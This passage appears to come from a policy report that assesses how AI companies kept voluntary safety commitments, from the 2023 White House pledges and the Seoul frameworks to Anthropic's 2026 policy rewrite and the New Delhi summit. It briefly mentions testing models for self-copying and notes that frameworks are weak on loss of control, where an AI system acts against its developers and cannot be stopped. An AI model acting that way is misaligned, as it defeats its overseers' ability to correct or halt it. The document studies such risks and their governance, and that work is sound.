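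Inflection scored zero on weight security, but in January 2025 it told the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed additional background checks handle them. If that is true, the zero reflected what Inflection had published rather than how it protected its weights. However, nobody outside the company seems to have checked the claim, and Inflection made it after the cutoff for the scores.

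The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also disputed some companies' claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

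These choices make it difficult to test whether companies are more likely to keep promises when outsiders can see whether they do. Public reporting scored much better than weight security, which fits that idea. But a study based on public documents would probably find the same pattern even if companies kept every promise equally well, because it cannot detect compliance that companies don't disclose.

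### Did the promises change what companies did?

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and did not score them for the period before July 2023, so they had no comparison group or baseline. They also searched for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. Firms in the 33/50 programme could similarly count pollution cuts they had made before the EPA invited them to join. Apple signed about a year and a half after the start of the search period.

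The July signatories scored higher than the September signatories, but this doesn't show that signing early helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better, and the detailed scores support this explanation. Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7%, about the same as the weaker companies in the later group. The other six July signatories, which included the largest technology companies and the best-known AI developers, averaged 74.4%. Such companies would probably have done more red-teaming and published more about it even without the White House commitments.

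There is direct evidence that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a comment on the July announcement by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the companies already tested their models before release and that several already published some information about them. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, another early report, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the terms, which officials had drawn up in consultation with technology leaders. Google later told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014. The text the companies signed also describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products", which is a good reason to do it without a promise.

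A more useful test is whether companies did the parts they were not already doing. The red-teaming commitment includes testing a model's capacity to copy itself. A year later, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests covering every risk on the White House's list. By this measure, the commitment did not lead most companies to test for everything they had agreed to cover.

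The commitments did not specify how carefully companies should test their models. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Because even rushed testing counts as testing, OpenAI could have kept its promise as worded while defeating much of its purpose.

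#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety association, is a more plausible result of the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety information. The timing suggests a connection, but new associations take time to plan, so the companies may have agreed to that promise because they already intended to create the Forum.

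Amazon and Meta made the same promise in July 2023 but did not join the forum until May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Their decision to join could have resulted from the promise, the summit, or neither.

The forum has lasted, and it has published technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks. Google says the founding members and philanthropic partners set up an AI Safety Fund with an initial $10 million for independent research. It is much harder to know whether members warn one another about dangerous capabilities, which was the purpose of the promise. Wang and colleagues credited seven companies with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they were members.

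Every signatory also received a point for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements with the institute, received the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

#### Bug bounties and watermarks

Bug bounties show how a company can meet a vague promise with a real change that does little for safety. Google told the Brennan Center that it had expanded its reward programmes to find more vulnerabilities in its AI systems. But Transformer reported in 2024 that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman said that such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment". He also said that OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks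 for this commitment at the end of the year. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the scoring criteria may have been easier to satisfy.

Eight of the 16 companies received no points for rewarding outside reports. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them. For this commitment at least, companies that disclosed nothing had probably done little.

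The evidence of changed behaviour is better for watermarks. After signing, Google extended its SynthID watermark from images and audio to video and text, although the White House had not asked for watermarks on text. It also joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Amazon built invisible watermarks into its Nova image and video models. Outsiders can check these steps more easily than claims about internal security.

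But these companies had other reasons to act. Many countries held elections in 2024, and that February, 27 technology companies, including Google and Amazon, signed an accord in Munich that also called for watermarks and similar tools. The White House promise may have sped up the work, but the record doesn't show how much of it was due to that promise rather than the elections, the accord or the companies' own plans.

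### What the companies reported

After one year, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories to describe their progress, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence on information sharing, outside reports of weaknesses and public reporting. Her review complements the later scores but does not independently confirm them, because she relied on what the companies told her.

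Heikkilä's review found more progress on red-teaming than on public reporting, while Wang and colleagues gave public reporting a mean of 64% and red-teaming only 35%. This is partly because Heikkilä covered only the leading companies, while Wang and colleagues covered all 16. Wang and colleagues also wanted published proof, and a company can more easily tell a journalist that it tests its models than publish documents showing how.

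In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to the 27 companies that had signed the Munich accord, and asked those that had also signed the White House commitments about both. Its study two months later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates companies only on the Munich accord. Just 12 of the 27 companies replied to the Center's request for an account, although the accord had committed them to transparency. Across three opportunities to report, the companies that took part addressed on average about two thirds of their commitments. The Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, according to its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

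The replies about the White House commitments varied a good deal in candour. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, described extensive testing of the Nova models, including work with other companies on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The security commitment was about protecting model weights, but she wrote about encrypting customers' data and did not mention weights. Google went through all eight commitments in turn. Under information sharing, it listed public projects and industry guidance but gave no example of warning another company or a government about a dangerous capability.

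Inflection was franker in its reply, which the Center released in the same collection as Schrantz's. The company acknowledged that it had no formal watermarking system and was still researching the options. Its 100% score for watermarking in the study by Wang and colleagues came entirely from free points.

Half of the signatories published an account of how they were meeting the commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. This is probably the commitments' clearest effect, since a company would be unlikely to report progress on commitments it hadn't made. The accounts gave journalists and researchers something to question, but the companies chose what to include and often offered no proof. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic's web page for matching each commitment to specific actions and recommended that other developers do the same.

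They also recommended tailoring commitments to each company's business. It makes little sense to ask a company that barely develops models to protect its model weights. The Biden administration did better in 2024, when the commitments it obtained against image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

### After the change of president

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. He did not undo the commitments, which were promises by the companies rather than orders from the government. The signatories had said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but a new administration had no duty to ask whether they were doing so.

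After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies about their plans for the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would keep them, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration, while Amazon, IBM and Salesforce made general statements about responsible AI. Amazon later told the Brennan Center more directly that it continued to invest in safety in line with the commitments.

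Around the beginning of March 2025, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the transparency section of its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits The Midas Project, a private watchdog group rather than a government office, with noticing the change, and adds that Anthropic left its pledges on image-based sexual abuse in place. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. The removal makes the promises harder for customers and staff to find, but it does not prove that Anthropic changed its practices.

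The change of president could have provided some of the missing evidence on whether federal pressure affected companies' behavior. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the pressure would weaken and companies would give safety a lower priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the commitments covered. If companies had cut back soon after the pressure eased, that would suggest it had mattered. If they had carried on as before, commercial motives would look more important, though habit and new state or foreign laws could also explain it.

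Wang and colleagues published their study in October 2025, but their evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so their scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They released their search scripts, sources and individual scores, so other researchers could repeat the exercise with newer documents. A drop in the scores would not necessarily mean that companies had abandoned safeguards, because a company that kept every safeguard but stopped writing about them would also lose points. With the White House no longer asking about the 2023 promises, companies had less reason to write about them.

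## Safety frameworks: the British request of 2023 and the Seoul deadline

The White House commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, but not what a company should do if it found one. In September 2023, the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, put that question to leading companies by asking them to publish their safety policies before the first international AI safety summit. Britain was to host the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

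### The request before Bletchley

The request went to Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered. Several repeated what companies had just promised the White House, such as protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated material. The most demanding new area was "responsible capability scaling", which the government would call a safety framework at Seoul. The government wanted each company to decide in advance at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work.

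Six of the seven companies published answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's announcement that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's page also lists a policy from Inflection, so all seven eventually replied. At the same time, the government released guidance with 42 recommended practices, which it said "do not represent government policy that must be enacted".

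Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six companies' answers with the government's guidance in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023). Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for every practice it clearly met, one for every practice it might meet and none for those it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

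The review says that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but that figure is a share of the available points, and a "maybe" earned half credit. A company that earned "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta. Anthropic could have earned its 82% (about 69 of 84 points) by clearly meeting anywhere from 27 to 34 of the 42 practices. The companies published on the same day as the guidance, so they had probably written for its nine general headings rather than the 42 specific practices. Anthropic seems to have read a question about training data as one about users' data, which accounts for most of the points it lost.

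The more useful finding is that only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. None of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. All of them met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought might be too vague.

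The request almost certainly caused the companies to publish, since they are unlikely to have described their policies under the same nine headings in the same month by coincidence. But most described what they already did. For the practice that required something new, the government received one existing policy and several promises.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, which opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024. On the first day, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists many firms that Donelan had not approached, including xAI, which had never publicly signed the White House commitments, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China.

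AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

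Anyone can check whether a company published a document by a certain date, but the promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model stayed below them. Companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the context of its release or "other relevant risk factors". The text stated that it should be possible to assess whether a company had crossed a threshold, but named no one to do so.

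The companies could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they announced the change and gave their reasons. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' deadline didn't depend on that work, so they wrote their own thresholds.

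Four developers later joined the original sixteen: 01.AI and MiniMax of China, and Magic and Nvidia of the United States. The UK government added new names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

### Who published, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, shows that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The table groups the frameworks by the date of their first version.

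| Period | First frameworks |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Between Seoul and the end of 2024 | Naver and Magic (both mid-2024) |
| Around the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (all February 2025; xAI's was a draft), Nvidia (early 2025) |
| After that, to March 2026 | No further developers |

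Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both among eight signatories that failed to keep the promise, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept it. Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a full framework.

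The total then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* still counted twelve, as did Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI and last updated in March 2026. METR's newer index, *Published company policies*, also tracks revisions, and by July 2026 Anthropic alone had issued nine versions of its framework.

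The other companies seem to have faced few consequences for missing the deadline. When Inflection signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the French summit, but no such framework had appeared by the time of METR's list. Unlike most signatories, Inflection had an excuse, because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit.

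### Did the deadline cause publication?

The Seoul deadline cannot have caused the first three frameworks, although it may have affected the timing of Google DeepMind's, which appeared four days before the summit. OpenAI's statement at the signing referred to the framework it had "adopted last year". Anthropic (2026) claims some of the credit. Its announcement of a later revision says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, though Google DeepMind's came eight months later. Both companies had told the British government in October 2023 that work was under way, so the White House, the British request and Anthropic's example could each have contributed.

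The evidence that the Seoul deadline influenced companies is much stronger for those that published later. Eight frameworks appeared between the Seoul summit and the end of February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. If the companies had published whenever they were ready, we would expect about one a month over those nine months, but six came out in February. xAI published a framework marked as a draft and did not finish it until August, which makes little sense unless it was trying to meet a deadline.

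Amazon, Meta and Microsoft offer a closer comparison, because the British government had already asked them about capability scaling in 2023. That request also had a date, but a company could meet it with a general account of its safety work. All three did so, then went more than fifteen months without publishing a framework. After they had promised a specific document by a specific summit, all three produced one in the month it was due. This is about as close to a natural experiment as these cases provide, because the same companies responded differently to a more specific promise.

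During the same months, the European Union was drafting a code of practice that would ask for similar documents, so the companies may have written their frameworks because they expected to need them soon anyway. That would not explain why so many published in the same few days. The deadline probably determined when these companies published, and for some, such as xAI, it may have determined whether they published at all. The lack of new frameworks after February 2025 also suggests that the pressure depended on the summit and ended with it.

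### What the frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and calculated a weighted average.

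| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The three developers that had frameworks before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published afterwards average 16%, so the deadline seems to have added mostly thin documents. The deadline doesn't explain the whole gap, because the early companies had more time to revise their frameworks and probably cared more about them to begin with. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Without G42, the later group averages 15%.

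The criteria describe what mature industries do, so the median score of 18% does not measure the share of their Seoul promises that companies kept. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational. They calculated that a company matching the best existing score on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing. However, a company that is far from building a dangerous model may find promises easier to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues place at the frontier.

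Some of the criteria correspond closely to the Seoul text. The companies had promised to define intolerable risk in a checkable way, yet every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what they meant. In most frameworks, the promise to stop became a statement that the company "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate". The frameworks did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how the company would decide whether to develop or release a model.

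The plans for reducing risk were weakest on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. The median score was 6%. Frameworks tended to describe research that might produce safeguards, which may accurately reflect the state of the science but gives outsiders nothing to check. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

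These scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a website that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

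### Revisions, and clauses about rivals

A company can also avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues were able to compare old and new wording because xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the research.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Commits to outside testing of safeguards | Says it "may" give outside testers unredacted publications |
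| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 | Sets an AI research threshold with an example: doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Refers to acceleration "from historical rates", with no number |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |

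A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework. In July 2025, a month before the final version appeared, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have removed the thresholds because it concluded they were badly chosen, or because it wanted to avoid its own limits.

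Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to revise their frameworks only if they published their reasons. On that reading, failing to explain the changes is easier to call a breach than weakening the wording.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's threshold similarly applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model might not meet it if a rival's model is already as dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

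The argument for such clauses is that a company achieves little by withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. The Stelling paper cites the Frontier Model Forum, which warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But risk can compound when several companies measure themselves against one another. Suppose two developers each allow themselves to pose 10% more risk than the other currently does. If they take turns releasing models, the tenth release will pose about 2.6 times the original risk, even though each release added no more than 10% to the one before. A fixed threshold would stop the increase at some point.

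### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has the longest public record, and some evidence suggests that it changed what the company did. It required stronger safeguards once a model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to comply, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards took effort and affected its products.

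The record also contains small breaches and relaxations. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated the stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger came mainly from users who got past a model's safeguards, and less from theft. Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic published them.

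The largest change to Anthropic's policy came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The new version no longer described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also recommended that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by states, which Anthropic had previously presented as something it would do itself. The company kept its existing protections.

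In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate the work of large research teams and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

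#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The argument depends on rivals carrying on regardless of a pause. It also depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making the world safer than its absence would, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

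Anthropic also gave reasons that are easier to check. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies gave unclear results. Some of the security it expected to need was beyond any company, and it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest security level "currently not possible". Governments had also done less than it had hoped. When it wrote the first version, Anthropic expected dangerous capabilities to persuade governments to act by the time the costliest safeguards were due, but by 2026 it saw an "anti-regulatory political climate". In the compliance model set out earlier, the cost of keeping the promise had risen and the chance of compulsion had fallen.

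#### The critics' replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a promise that the company could not.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was always conditional. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to cases where any other developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In those cases Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The defence is therefore fairly good for the 2024 policy but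 poor for the original. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its pledge was binding.

They were critical at first and became more favourable. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding, so they prefer dropping the pledge openly. They still think that a broken pledge would have attracted much more scrutiny than a risk report disclosing unacceptable risk, and that an actual pause might have pushed governments to act. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have added easy unconditional promises, such as requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. They argue that if only collective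 action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before the promise was tested. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

Criticism led to some minor changes, but none restored the original promise. In April 2026, after readers raised the point, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. The July version says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports.

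#### The Seoul promise and the governments

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. A developer that releases such a model because its rivals are doing the same has not kept its risks below a fixed limit. But the Seoul text lets companies choose how to define their thresholds, and a company could define intolerable risk by how much it adds to the risk competitors already pose. Anthropic also explained its reasons at length, as the text requires. A government could have argued that Anthropic broke the promise, but the case would not have been clear.

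No government appears to have made that case in public, against Anthropic or the companies that revised their frameworks with less explanation. The British government that negotiated the commitments lost office in July 2024, and the text gave its successor no formal role in judging compliance. Individual parliamentarians, rather than a government, publicly accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise with its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By early 2026 governments also had less need for the Seoul text, because California, New York and the European Union had adopted rules on safety frameworks.

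## International summits and company reporting after Seoul

The companies at Seoul had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, so Paris was the obvious place for governments to ask about them. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI, the summits began with three aims: to build agreement on the science of frontier AI risk, to give companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to work towards cooperation on cross-border risks. But France changed the purpose of the meeting, renaming it the AI Action Summit and giving much more room to other subjects.

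### Paris, February 2025

The statement governments signed in Paris dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, a summary by the trade association techUK, mentions support for digital public goods, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. Companies seem to have made no new safety promises at the summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes company commitments at Seoul and New Delhi but none at Paris.

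The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement, for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Britain thought the statement did too little on national security. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance. France had reason not to dwell on the Seoul deadline because its leading developer, Mistral AI, had missed it.

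The Seoul commitments did get some attention in Paris. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, places them in the summit's "Trust in AI" track. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported a discussion in Paris where one speaker objected to phrases in the frameworks such as "we may decide" and suggested giving the commitments a basis in legislation. Sara Hooker of Cohere told the audience that her company's response had focused on privacy, security and the effects of data and language. Those concerns are reasonable for a company that sells to businesses, but the Seoul text had asked for frameworks about severe risks.

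Outsiders did most of the checking. Their work includes METR's list, the Stelling study and *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Institute's paper assessed whether companies had put their frameworks into practice as well as published them. It rated two signatories as having substantially done so, one as still working on it, and two others as unclear. The top rating relied on the companies' own survey answers, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection.

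### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, which drew about 600,000 people and delegations from more than 100 countries. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists the seven themes of the summit's declaration, including skills, wider access to AI, trustworthy and energy-efficient systems, scientific discovery and economic growth. India focused more on how countries could use AI than on how developers should build the next models.

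On 19 February, thirteen developers agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven of them: the foreign companies Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also signed commitments at Seoul. The eleven do not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

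The companies made two promises. The first was to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs and skills. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that companies could publish these directly or through international collaborations. The second was to test how well their systems work in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "two significant commitments" but listed four, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The last three were versions of the promise about languages and cultures.

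The table compares these promises with the ones companies made at Seoul.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Patterns of use, and performance across languages and cultures |
| Main product | A safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Usage statistics and multilingual tests |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None reported |
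| Limit on releasing a model | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None reported |
| Signatories | 16, later 20 | 13 |

The Seoul promises were vague about thresholds, but a company that had published no framework by February 2025 had clearly broken its promise. It is hard to see what would count as a breach of the New Delhi promises. The second asks companies to "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", as quoted in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire for AI companies. A developer that tested its model in two languages of its own choosing could reasonably claim to have complied.

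In the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, companies also promised to share details they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. Accounts of the New Delhi commitments mention no similar promises.

At least one company, Anthropic, was already doing part of what it promised in New Delhi. About a year earlier, Axios had reported Anthropic's statistics on how people used its model, Claude. In 57% of cases people worked with Claude on a task, and in 43% Claude did the task for them. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of queries. The promise may have mattered more for companies that published less, but this would be difficult to tell because the promise had no deadline or required format.

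The public knew less about the harms of AI than about its use. The non-profit Partnership on AI examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that the public had more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. The New Delhi commitments did not ask companies to publish figures on incidents, although companies could have anonymised them in much the same way as usage statistics.

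### The argument over the wider agenda

Singh and colleagues argue for India's approach. They say a few companies in a few countries dominate the discussion of AI, while many developing countries have more immediate questions, such as whether a tool that works in one country's courts or clinics would work in another's. Rules that ignore those questions could help the leading companies and countries keep their advantage. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

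India also obtained much broader agreement for its declaration. Nolan reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations just after the summit, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries and two organisations. China and Russia endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had not endorsed the one from Paris. Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration referred to AI safety.

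| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

Counting words is a crude way to measure an agenda. The New Delhi declaration used the phrase "secure and trusted AI", which partly overlaps with safety, and one of the summit's working groups proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, includes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project. Testing in more languages can also improve safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu.

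Critics were more concerned about what companies had not promised. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them. LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* reported that Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the company commitments but said they did not address "how safety decisions are actually made at the frontier". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He thought any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

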